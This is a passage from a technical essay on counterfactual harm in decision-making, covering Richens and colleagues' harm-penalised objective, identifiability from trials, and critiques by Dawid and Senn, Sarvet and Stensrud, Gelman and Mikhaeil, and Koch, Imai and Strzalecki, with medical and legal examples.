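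The two kinds of objective still differ in whether an agent can act on new causal knowledge. Suppose pharmacologists discover in the laboratory that the allergy now affects treatment 1 instead of treatment 2. A harm-averse agent can add this to its causal model and switch treatments. An agent with a fixed J cannot use the discovery, because its scores depend only on the survival rates, which have not changed. The theorems therefore show that a harm-averse agent needs an objective that depends on this kind of knowledge, but not that the agent could acquire the knowledge by itself.

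### Learned models and simulations

Richens and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results, "taken at face value", assume that the agent knows the structural causal model, and that this is unlikely in complex domains. They suggest penalising the largest possible harm or using approximate models, and point out that people reason about counterfactuals without perfect causal models.

Two examples show how harm might be estimated. In the first, a deep learning model generates the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. Another model predicts the years of good-quality life associated with the real scan and the generated one, and the difference measures the harm done by the disease. In the second, an agent chooses a sequence of treatments for depression. At each step, its reward falls by λ times the harm, measured against the treatment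 that standard rules would have prescribed.

It is hard to tell whether an approximate model is good. Training usually rewards a model for matching the data, but both models of the treatments match the trial data perfectly and differ on which treatment kills people who would have lived. The same is true of De Lara's two models of the dose trial. A neural network trained on such data may still give a definite answer, but that answer comes from the network's architecture and its designers' assumptions, and the data cannot show whether it is right.

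The comparison with people has a similar weakness. A doctor who sees a patient go into shock minutes after an injection has good reason to think the injection caused it, but she is relying on what she knows about allergies, not just on survival rates. This suggests that an agent with knowledge of mechanisms could judge harm sensibly, but not that predicting outcomes well would be enough.

Richens and colleagues' best answer is that the noise is known in a simulation. A programmer can run a simulated patient twice with the same random numbers, once with the treatment and once without, and observe both potential outcomes. This solves the problem for an agent that acts only inside a simulation, but for real patients the answer depends on the programmer's assumptions. If the programmer made the allergy independent of robustness, treatment 2 will have a harm of 0.1 only because of that assumption.

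### Which counterfactual losses a trial can compare

An agent choosing between treatments does not need to know the expected loss of each one, only which is smaller. This is easier to learn from a trial, and Koch and Imai prove exactly when it is possible. Let d be the decision and let y₀, y₁ and so on be a person's potential outcomes under each option. Trials determine the difference in expected loss between every two policies, in every population, if and only if the loss has the form

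ℓ(d; y₀, y₁, …) = w(y₀, y₁, …) + ω₀(d, y₀) + ω₁(d, y₁) + …

Koch and Imai call such a loss additive. The term w can be any function of the potential outcomes, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when the agent compares two policies. Without w, additivity reduces to the condition described earlier, under which trials determine the expected loss itself.

To see whether the harm penalty is additive, let the loss be minus the harm-penalised utility of a patient who cares only about surviving:

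| How the patient responds | Loss if treated | Loss if untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without treatment | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lives only with treatment | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lives only without treatment | λ | −1 | 1 + λ |
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Koch and Imai show that, with two options and two outcomes, a loss is additive only if the differences in the top and bottom rows add up to the same number as the differences in the two middle rows. Here the sums are 0 and λ, so the loss is not additive unless λ = 0. The cause is again that the harm term multiplies two potential outcomes.

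Koch and Imai explain the condition by comparing two populations. In the first, treatment makes no difference to any patient, and half of them survive. In the second, half survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A trial would find a 50% survival rate with and without treatment in both populations. An agent with an additive loss must make the same recommendation for both, but a harm-averse agent is indifferent in the first and recommends against treatment in the second, where treating everyone would lower its score by 0.5 × λ.

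Some other counterfactual concerns do pass the test. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a death and adds 0.5 whenever the patient would have lived under the option the doctor rejected. This loss is additive because the extra 0.5 does not depend on whether the patient actually dies. If 80% of patients survive with treatment and 50% survive without it, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 with treatment and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 without it.

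But the doctor could have reached the same decision without counterfactuals. She would get the same difference of 0.45 by assigning a loss of 1.5 to each death and no other losses. Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two options, every additive loss ranks all policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, one that depends only on the decision and its actual outcome. So if the choice is between treating and not treating, a counterfactual loss is either impossible to evaluate from trials or unnecessary.

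With three or more options, an ordinary loss cannot always replace an additive one, as Koch and Imai's example of the judge shows. A crime costs 1, supervision costs 0.03 and detention costs 0.3, and detention always prevents crime. Of the people arrested, 45% would commit no crime under supervision. The judge also regrets being stricter than necessary. Suppose that detention costs another 0.4 if the person would have committed no crime when released, and a further 0.4 if they would have committed none under supervision. Unnecessary supervision costs another 0.04. The expected losses then depend on how many people would commit no crime if released:

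| Decision | 40% would commit no crime if released | 20% would commit no crime if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Supervise | 0.596 | 0.588 |
| Detain | 0.640 | 0.560 |

The judge supervises everyone in the first case and detains everyone in the second. An ordinary loss cannot make the judge switch, because each option has the same outcomes in both cases. Yet the judge can calculate all six numbers from a trial.

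Koch and Imai note that additive losses also fit the statistician Philip Dawid's approach, which uses only the separate distribution of each potential outcome. Harm-penalised utility does not fit this approach, because harm depends on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes.

### Assuming that a treatment never hurts

We can learn more from a trial if we assume monotonicity. With two options, this means that nobody who would live untreated would die if treated. With more than two, it means that the options can be ordered so that anyone who would live under one would also live under every later one. Koch and Imai prove that when outcomes are binary, monotonicity makes every counterfactual loss additive.

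Trials then determine the harm of each action. If an action comes after the default in this order, it harms nobody. If it comes before the default, everyone who survives the action would also have survived the default, so the harm is the drop in the survival rate. An action with survival rate p therefore scores

p − λ × max{0, p₀ − p},

where p₀ is the survival rate under the default.

This score always increases with p, so for a patient who cares only about surviving, the harm-averse agent makes the same choice as one that maximises survival, whatever λ is. Monotonicity therefore makes the harm penalty redundant in this case, even though it also makes harm measurable.

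It is also a strong assumption. A drop in the survival rate would show that a treatment hurts some patients, but a rise would not show that it hurts no one. Suppose every patient who would survive untreated would also survive with treatment 1, and every patient who would survive with treatment 1 would also survive with treatment 2. Since the two treatments have equal survival rates, the same patients would then survive with either one. The allergy in the first model violates this assumption. Researchers would have to rule out such reactions in other ways, such as by studying how the drug works in the body.

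### Tests that separate the patients

Better information about patients can reduce the problem without any assumption about harm. Suppose that a test shows before treatment whether a patient is robust, meaning that she would survive the disease untreated. In the first model of the treatments, a trial that used the test would find these survival rates:

| Patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
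|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Not robust | 0% | 60% | 80% |

An agent that maximises survival now gives treatment 2 to the patients who aren't robust and either treatment 1 or nothing to the others. 90% of patients survive, compared with 80% when everyone gets the same treatment. The agent also harms nobody, because the patients who die after treatment 2 would all have died without it. A harm-averse agent would make the same choices for any positive λ.

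Like the allergy test described earlier, this test would let the agent tell the two models apart. A death after treatment 2 is a harm if and only if the patient was robust, so the agent can use the trial to determine the harm.

Tests for the other hidden factors would have different effects:

| Test before treatment | What a survival-maximising agent does | Patients who survive | Patients harmed |
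|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives either treatment | 80% | 0% or 10% |
| Robustness | Gives treatment 2 only to patients who aren't robust | 90% | 0% |
| Resistance to treatment 1 | Gives treatment 2 to resistant patients, treatment 1 to the rest | 92% | 4% |
| Allergy to treatment 2 | Gives treatment 1 to allergic patients, treatment 2 to the rest | 96% | 0% |

Testing for resistance saves more patients than testing for robustness, but some harm remains. Resistant patients still have a 50% chance of surviving untreated and an 80% chance with treatment 2, and the trial still cannot show how many of them treatment 2 harms. An agent with λ above 3 that knew the true model would leave them untreated.

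An imperfect test also helps. Suppose the test for robustness is wrong for 10% of robust patients and 10% of the others. The agent gives treatment 1 to patients who test as robust and treatment 2 to the rest, and 88% of all patients survive. Of the half who test as not robust, 10% would have survived without treatment, so treatment 2 can harm at most 10% of that half, or 5% of all patients. In the first model, it harms 1% of all patients.

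Past observations of a person can help an agent predict how its actions would affect her. In *Counterfactuals for the Future*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023) consider a school deciding which students to tutor. Part of the variation in test scores comes from factors the school has not measured, such as family income and parental encouragement. If these factors stay the same from year to year, a student's score last year helps predict how she would do next year with and without tutoring. If they change a lot, the score may still help to estimate what would have happened last year had the school decided differently, but it is a poor guide to next year.

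A doctor could use the same idea with a chronic disease by observing a patient first without a drug and then with it. This would not work for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The patient's condition must also be stable enough that how she did earlier shows what would happen now without the drug.

Better tests do not refute Theorem 4, because an outcome shift could stop the test from predicting survival. For example, a new strain of the disease might kill robust patients too. How serious this worry is depends on how likely such shifts are, which the theorem does not address.

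### Recording the cause of death

Richens and colleagues introduce the two treatments by saying that the doctor causes the deaths in one case and the disease causes them in the other. This suggests a simpler solution, recording why each patient died and penalising deaths caused by the treatment. The cause of death is part of the outcome, so an agent with a factual objective could use it.

This would help with the two models considered so far. Suppose J is 1 if the patient lives, 0 if she dies of the disease and −0.5 if she dies of an allergic reaction. In the first model, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In the second model, the allergic deaths follow treatment 1, so the scores are reversed. The agent chooses the harmless treatment in both models.

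But a death caused by the treatment is not always a harm on the counterfactual comparative account. In the first model, treatment 2 causes fatal allergic reactions in 20% of patients, and half of them would have died untreated, so the treatment harms 10%. Counting the recorded deaths would overstate the harm by a factor of two, because death certificates don't show whether a patient would have survived the disease.

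The opposite mistake is also possible. In a hypothetical third model, treatment 1 weakens the immune system, so 10% of patients die of the disease when they would have survived untreated. Another 10% die of the disease as they would have anyway. Treatment 2 still causes fatal allergic reactions in 20% of patients, but none of them would have survived untreated. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, and only treatment 1 does harm. An agent that penalises allergic deaths still chooses treatment 1, because all the deaths recorded under it are from the disease.

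### Whether there is a fact to know

All of this assumes that each patient either would or would not have survived untreated, even if nobody can find out which. Structural causal models include this assumption, because their noise terms determine what would happen under every action. If survival depends partly on chance events that have not yet happened when the doctor decides, there may be no fact about whether a patient would have survived untreated.

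Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that this is a serious problem for the counterfactual comparative account. On the standard view, a claim about what would have happened is true only if it holds in all the nearest possible worlds, which match the actual world until about the time of the event and obey the same laws afterwards. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics make those laws chancy, so the nearest worlds include some very strange ones. In nearly all the nearest worlds where you let go of a ball, it falls, but in a few it hangs in the air.

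Pitcovski and Peet argue that almost nothing is determinately harmful. Suppose a woman dies at 20. In three of the nearest worlds where she lives on, the rest of her life has a value of 2, 4 or 6. In another, a freak quantum event damages the pain centre of her brain, and the rest of her life has a value of −10. Her death is then indeterminate between a harm of 6 and a benefit of 10. They argue that nearly every event has some outlandish alternative like the quantum event.

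Philosophers can avoid this by ignoring improbable worlds, for example by asking what happens in most of the nearest ones. But Pitcovski and Peet show that this approach leads to odd results when something improbable happens. In their example, a person's life is heading for a value of −100, and a process begins that would raise it to 150. An event E stops the process, but then a freak occurrence that E made possible raises the value to 200.

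Without E, the value would have been 150, so E benefited the person by 50. Now suppose E had not happened. In most of the worlds nearest to that one in which E happens, there is no freak occurrence and the value is −100, so the absence of E would have been a benefit of 250. Each alternative is better for the person than the other, and the absence of E would have been the larger benefit even though it leads to a worse life. Pitcovski and Peet tentatively favour giving up the counterfactual comparative account, though they say no other account explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

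The definition used by Richens and colleagues largely avoids both problems. It weights each alternative outcome by its probability, so a very improbable one adds very little to the harm. It also keeps the noise the same when the action changes. Changing the action and then changing it back therefore restores the original outcome, so the odd result about E cannot arise.

Keeping the noise fixed is reasonable in some cases. If Alice declines a bet on a horse and the horse wins, it seems right to say she would have won the bet, even if the race was a matter of chance, because her bet would not have affected the race. Keeping the noise fixed is less clearly reasonable for a treatment that changes what happens in a patient's body, because the chance events that follow the treatment may have no counterpart in what would have happened without it.

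Suppose that every patient has a 50% chance of surviving untreated and an 80% chance with either treatment, and that the chance events under each option are unrelated. The natural measure of harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. The treatments don't differ in any hidden way, and the agent can calculate the harm from the survival rates alone.

But a trial cannot show that patients are like this. Perhaps half of them have a 90% chance of surviving untreated and the other half a 10% chance. If treatment 2 kills 40% of the first group and nobody in the second, its harm is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. If it kills 40% of the second group and nobody in the first, its harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. In both cases, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment 2, so the agent would still have to find out how patients' chances differ.

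## Whether it is rational to count harm as well as outcomes

Suppose a patient must choose between treatments 1 and 2 and knows that the first model is true, so only treatment 2 can kill someone who would have lived untreated. She doesn't know whether she is robust, resistant or allergic, and her chance of living is 80% with either treatment. If living is all she cares about, she seems to gain nothing by insisting on treatment 1.

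The choice of treatment affects which patients live. In the table of eight kinds of patient, 16% live with treatment 1 but die with treatment 2, and another 16% live with treatment 2 but die with treatment 1. Everyone in the second group would have died untreated. The first group includes robust patients, 10% of all patients, who would have lived untreated, and the harm penalty favours treatment 1 because treatment 2 would kill them. With no treatment as the default, penalising harm has the same effect as counting the death of a robust patient as 1 + λ deaths and any other death as one.

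Richens and colleagues defend this extra weight by appealing to "first, do no harm". Several statisticians think that it is a mistake.

### The case for looking only at outcomes

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach to treatment "dangerously misguided". They are responding mainly to Judea Pearl and his collaborators, but also cite Richens and colleagues as taking the same approach. Their rule is to give each patient the treatment with the best expected outcome, given what the doctor knows about her. If the outcome is recovery, no other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. A rule that penalises harm therefore either does equally well or leads to fewer recoveries, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

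Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, likewise argue that more people will in general die if policy-makers use counterfactual utilities. They say they are not promoting either approach, but most of their considerations count against penalising counterfactual harm. They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist harm", which occurs when a patient receives a treatment with a lower expected utility than no treatment, given her relevant features. Treatment 2 does no interventionist harm to patients whom the doctor cannot tell apart, because it raises their chance of living from 50% to 80%.

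Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics in practice may be closer to the interventionist definition. Doctors must meet a standard of due care. If trials show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one, a doctor can meet that standard with either, even if some patients die who would have lived on the other treatment.

They interpret malpractice law similarly. American courts ask whether the patient would have escaped the bad outcome "but for" what the doctor did, which sounds like a counterfactual test. On one interpretation, though, a doctor is liable only if the answer could have been determined at the time of treatment. That would require the patient to have been certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it, which a clinical trial could in principle establish. A doctor who gave treatment 2 would then not be liable, because it had only a 10% chance of harming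 the patient.

Both pairs of authors also doubt that potential outcomes are real. Dawid and Senn think that they make sense only in a fully deterministic universe, and that even there we would lack the information to use them. Sarvet and Stensrud add that a patient never finds out how she would have fared if treated differently, so nobody can directly observe how well a harm-averse policy did by its own standard, whereas a hospital that aims to maximise survival can count its survivors.

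One of Dawid and Senn's arguments assumes what it is meant to prove. They compare a patient's potential outcomes to a characteristic that the doctor has not measured. A doctor who doesn't know its value has to average over the possible values, which gives the ordinary recovery rates, so they conclude that considering potential outcomes adds nothing. This is correct if only recovery matters. But if the death of a robust patient counts for more, the average also includes the expected harm, which the recovery rates do not determine.

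### What the penalty can cost in lives

The objection about lost lives is harder to answer. Suppose researchers improve treatment 2 so that only 10% of patients are allergic to it, and the allergy is still independent of robustness. The treatment now saves 90% of patients and has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. For every 1,000 patients, the two treatments compare as follows:

| | Treatment 1 | Improved treatment 2 |
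|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 200 | 100 |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 50 |
| Expected harm-penalised utility | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.05λ |

If λ is above 2, the agent prefers treatment 1. A hospital with λ = 3 would let 100 more of every 1,000 patients die to avoid 50 deaths among patients who would have lived without treatment.

Any patient who only wants to live would choose the improved treatment. The robust patients would be safer with treatment 1, but none of them knows that she is robust. If the hospital gave treatment 1, it would therefore be acting against the wishes of everyone it treats.

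The objection does not apply to avoiding strictly harmful actions, because avoiding them never lowers expected utility. A hospital could maximise survival first and use harm only to break ties. It would give treatment 1 when both treatments save 80% of patients, and treatment 2 when an improved version saves 90%. But it would also switch to treatment 2 if one more patient in a million survived with it, even if it killed thousands who would have lived untreated. Anyone who wants harm to count for more than this has to accept some additional deaths, because for any positive λ the harm penalty will sometimes outweigh a gain in survival.

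### Mueller and Pearl's example

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defended the counterfactual approach in *Personalized decision making* (2023) and again in *The meaning of "harm" in personalized medicine* (2025), a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article. Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, and these rates are the same for men and women. Mueller and Pearl also suppose that there are data from ordinary practice, where patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug:

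| | Take it and recover | Take it and don't recover | Decline it and recover | Decline it and don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 19% | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |

Suppose the trial recruited the same kinds of people as those in ordinary practice. If every man took the drug, 49% would recover. Men who choose the drug in ordinary practice and recover already make up 49% of all men, so none of the men who decline it would recover on it. If no man took the drug, 21% would recover. Men who decline it and recover already make up 21% of all men, so none of the men who choose it would recover without it. The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. The same reasoning shows that it benefits 28% of women and harms none.

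The trial alone does not show this difference between men and women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They also compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider necessary even for analysing real quantities.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that a doctor who looks only at outcomes can use the same data. The doctor can ask a patient what he would choose, which is a fact about him, like his age. Among men who would decline the drug, 70% recover without it and none recover with it, so the doctor should not give it to them.

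| Policy | Men who recover | Women who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 21% | 21% |
| Treat everybody | 49% | 49% |
| Treat those who want the drug | 70% | 40% |

The doctor should follow men's wishes and treat all women. Neither policy harms anyone.

Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a more general result for cases where the two sources of data can be combined. The data show that a treatment harms somebody if and only if they show that it lowers the survival rate among those who would choose it or among those who would not. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that nobody needs counterfactual reasoning to determine whether a treatment does harm.

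This result does not settle how much weight to give harm once we have found it. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who doesn't know what a male patient would have chosen. If she requires the benefit to be more than three times the harm, which corresponds to λ = 2, she will not treat him, because the benefit (49%) is less than three times the harm (21%). If she applies this rule to all such men, 21% recover instead of 49%. A doctor who maximises recoveries would treat them all, though she can accept that the drug harms 21% of them. When the data leave open whether there is any harm, as the survival rates for treatments 1 and 2 do, neither approach can detect it.

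The example also depends on unusual numbers. We can calculate the exact harm to men only because each group of men is certain not to recover under one of the options. Sarvet and Stensrud note that the patients in the example are exceptionally good at avoiding certain death.

Combining data from trials and ordinary practice is also risky, as Dawid and Senn illustrate with the TARGET study of osteoarthritis. Some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen, using nearly identical protocols. Yet the patients in the two parts of the study differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed even among those who took lumiracoxib. Data from a trial and from ordinary practice are likely to differ more than this. Even without these problems, Mueller and Pearl's example is a better argument for asking patients what they want than for penalising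 harm.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case in which harm aversion looks plainly irrational. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that has six chambers and one bullet, but she may switch to a gun with seven chambers and one bullet. Switching raises her chance of living from 5/6 to 6/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, there are four cases:

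| What would happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| She lives with either gun | 30/42 |
| She lives only with the seven-chamber gun | 6/42 |
| She lives only with the six-chamber gun | 5/42 |
| She dies with either gun | 1/42 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use a utility function that adds half a point if switching saves her life and subtracts a full point if switching kills her. The expected value of switching is then

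0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so she should keep the more dangerous gun.

Harm-penalised utility can lead to the same choice. With the six-chamber gun as the default, keeping it scores 5/6 and switching scores 6/7 − λ × 5/42. Switching therefore changes the score by (1 − 5λ)/42, which is a loss if λ is above 0.2.

The result gets worse as λ increases. If the other gun has n chambers, the agent switches only if n is greater than 6 + 5λ. With λ = 10, a value Richens and colleagues use for aripiprazole, the other gun would need more than 56 chambers, so the agent would keep a gun that kills one player in six rather than switch to one that kills one in fifty.

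Gelman and Mikhaeil compare this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works for everyone except the sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the seventh who have another, independent condition. Doctors have to use the same antidote for everybody. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching to the new antidote would kill particular people who, because of their genes, would have survived with the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil want to allow for harm aversion here without having to recommend the six-chamber gun.

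The proposed solution is to average over pure chance before comparing the options. Every player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other, so switching improves everyone's chance by 1/42. The value of switching is half of this, 1/84, which is positive, so the player should switch. In the snakebite case, each patient's genes determine what will happen to her, so there is no chance to average over. The value of switching antidotes is therefore still −1/21.

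On this proposal, an action harms a person only if it lowers her own chance of a good outcome, which would change the calculated harm of many treatments. In the earlier case where every patient has the same chances of living, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0.1, but averaging first gives zero.

A structural causal model doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because the spin of a cylinder and a patient's genes both go into the noise. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) generalises Pearl's account so that it no longer assumes a deterministic world. Even so, it treats the outcomes with the two guns as independent, which is enough to still get the −1/21. The player gets better advice only if we average before we apply the penalty.

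It can be hard to say which kinds of uncertainty we should average over. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. Under an alternative plan, it would instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The numbers determine in advance who would leave, as genes do in the snakebite case, but they are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil think that averaging could make sense here as well, and that the right model depends on why someone wanted to give harm extra weight.

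### Three treatments that form a circle

Harm comparisons can also be inconsistent with one another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with a hypothetical patient who has latent tuberculosis and three options. The outcomes are ordered from worst to best:

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
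| 2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

These rates limit how many patients could do better or worse after a switch:

| Switch | Patients who do better | Patients who do worse |
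|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. She will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. If she were willing to pay a small fee for each switch, someone could keep charging her to repeat this cycle until she ran out of money. Decision theorists call this a money pump and usually take it as a sign of irrational preferences.

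Sawant and Stensrud recommend maximising expected utility, which cannot rank the options in a circle once the utilities are fixed. If each outcome's utility is its number in the list, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Other utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order can produce any ranking of the options. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed.

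The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients are worse off and ignores by how much, as Sawant and Stensrud point out. The harm that Richens and colleagues define does take the amount into account, and their objective cannot produce this circle. Suppose an agent with a positive λ treats the patient's current treatment a as the default, and switches to treatment b only if

E[U_b] − E[U_a] ≥ λ × E[max{0, U_a − U_b}],

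where U_a and U_b are the patient's utilities under the two treatments. The right-hand side is the penalty for harm and can't be negative, so no switch lowers expected utility. A full circle would bring expected utility back to where it started, so none of the switches in it could raise expected utility either. Each switch would then have to harm nobody and benefit nobody, which is possible only if every patient does equally well under all the treatments.

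In the tuberculosis example with utilities from 1 to 6, this agent keeps each patient on the treatment she already has, because every switch would harm some patients and leave expected utility at 3.5.

### What a fixed default changes

The doctor who counts patients can avoid the circle by comparing every treatment with the same default. Each treatment then has a single score, the share of patients who do better than under the default minus the share who do worse. Ranking treatments by this score cannot lead to a circle.

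| Default | Score of no treatment | Score of strong antibiotics | Score of weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 to 1/3 | −2/3 to −1/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | −1/3 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 2/3 | −1/3 to 0 | 0 |

But the doctor's choice now depends on the default. Except in the extreme cases where a score is exactly 0, she makes one of the three switches that formed the circle: from a default of no treatment to strong antibiotics, from strong antibiotics to weak ones, or from weak antibiotics to no treatment.

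A fixed default also makes the doctor ignore some comparisons that matter to her patients. When the default is no treatment, she prefers strong antibiotics to weak ones, although at least half of her patients would do better on the weak ones. She compares each drug only with no treatment, even if she cannot leave patients untreated.

The harm-averse agent has a similar problem. If its default is always no treatment and its utilities run from 1 to 6, it leaves patients untreated at any positive λ. If its default is always strong antibiotics, it gives those instead. Its choices are consistent as long as the default stays the same, but its choice among these three treatments depends only on the default.

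### Preferences over what would have happened

The classical standard for consistent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed axioms for choices between uncertain prospects. The usual modern version has four:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R.
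- Independence: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a lottery between P and R to a lottery between Q and R with the same odds.
- Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some lottery between P and R is better than Q, and some other lottery between them is worse.

A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Gelman and Mikhaeil object that utilities violate the axioms when they depend on outcomes that didn't happen. This is true if we describe prospects only by what actually happens. Treatments 1 and 2 are then the same prospect, an 80% chance of living, so no one could consistently prefer one to the other.

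In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki describe prospects more fully, so that each possible result includes the decision, the patient's measured characteristics and all her potential outcomes. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the result then depends on whether she would have lived untreated, so a utility function can give the two cases different values. Expected harm-penalised utility is an ordinary expected utility over these fuller results, so it satisfies all four axioms. As Koch, Imai and Strzalecki say, this follows immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

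The circular preferences in the tuberculosis case no longer violate transitivity either. Taking strong antibiotics instead of no treatment is a different prospect from taking them instead of weak antibiotics, because the patient has forgone something different. No prospect therefore appears in more than one of the three pairwise choices.

A doctor whose preferences run in a circle still loses money if she compares two treatments at a time and pays for each switch, however we describe her preferences. To see when this can happen, we have to translate preferences over the fuller results back into choices between treatments with known outcome probabilities. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki call such a translation a projection and study two kinds.

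In the menu-dependent projection, an option's value depends on the other options available. The doctor who compares tuberculosis treatments in pairs chooses this way, and so does anyone who wants to avoid regretting the option they turned down. Such choices can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki show that, when people choose between two options at a time, cycles are impossible for every joint distribution only if the utility is an ordinary utility of the outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option the person chooses, and so never affects the choice.

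The context-dependent projection fixes the full list of options and the joint distribution of their outcomes in advance. Each option gets one score, and the person takes the highest-scoring option available. Her choices are therefore transitive, but they can depend on an option she cannot take.

Under harm-penalised utility with a fixed default, a decision can depend on what would happen under an option the agent was never going to take. Suppose a hospital with λ = 3 must give either treatment 1 or the improved treatment 2. It gives treatment 1, which scores 0.8 against 0.75. Now suppose a new strain of the disease kills every untreated patient, while the survival rates with the two treatments stay at 80% and 90%. Neither treatment can now do any harm, because every patient would die without treatment, so the hospital gives treatment 2 instead.

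Someone who cares only about outcomes would call this a mistake, because neither available treatment has changed. But a harm-averse doctor can reply that the deaths after the improved treatment 2 no longer include anyone who would have lived without it. We cannot determine which of them is right by checking for consistency.

### Whether averaging first is consistent

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution to the roulette problem. They point out that treating outcomes as random does not by itself change anything, since the joint distribution of potential outcomes stays the same. The advice changes because Gelman and Mikhaeil apply the utility function to chances of survival instead of to life and death. But there are many ways to extend a utility function from certain outcomes to chances. One formula for the value of switching guns is

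0.5 × (1 − p₀) × p₁ − p₀ × (1 − p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of living with the six-chamber and the seven-chamber gun. If each of these is 0 or 1, the formula agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil's utility. With 5/6 and 6/7, it gives −1/21 again.

Gelman and Mikhaeil can reasonably reply that they originally defined the value of switching in terms of the difference between two utilities, and that a chance of survival is a natural measure of the utility of a gamble with one's life. The product formula in effect treats the outcomes as independent and brings back the comparison they wanted to avoid.

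The second criticism is that averaging first violates the independence axiom. Suppose everyone in one population lives only if treated, and everyone in another lives only if untreated. Treating everyone has a value of 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. By the independence axiom, a 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the second should therefore be better than the second for certain. But if we average first, people have a 40% chance of living with treatment and a 60% chance without it. Treatment makes them worse off on average, so its value is 0, the same as in the second population.

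Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also show that, when there are two options, this kind of averaging usually leads to the same choices as an ordinary utility. In the roulette case, it leads to choosing the gun with the better odds. Averaging over a whole population removes harm aversion entirely. Gelman and Mikhaeil want to average only over the chance that remains for each individual, so harm aversion still affects choices between the two antidotes.

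### Whether the preference is a good one

Satisfying the axioms does little to recommend a set of preferences, because someone who wanted as many patients as possible to die could satisfy them too. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki identify the additional axiom that separates Dawid and Senn from Richens and colleagues. It requires us to be indifferent between two populations that have the same measured characteristics, receive the same treatment and have the same distribution of actual outcomes, whatever would have happened under other treatments. Adding it to the other four axioms reduces every counterfactual utility to an ordinary one, but accepting those four does not commit us to accepting or rejecting it.

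Koch, Imai and Strzalecki give a legal example where the advice from the roulette case seems sensible. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may keep that person in jail until trial. The numbers are the same as for the guns. About 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released, and 86% if the judge imposed bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and leads to one for 12%. A judge who cares more about the harm of coercion than about its benefits would release people, although slightly more of them would be rearrested.

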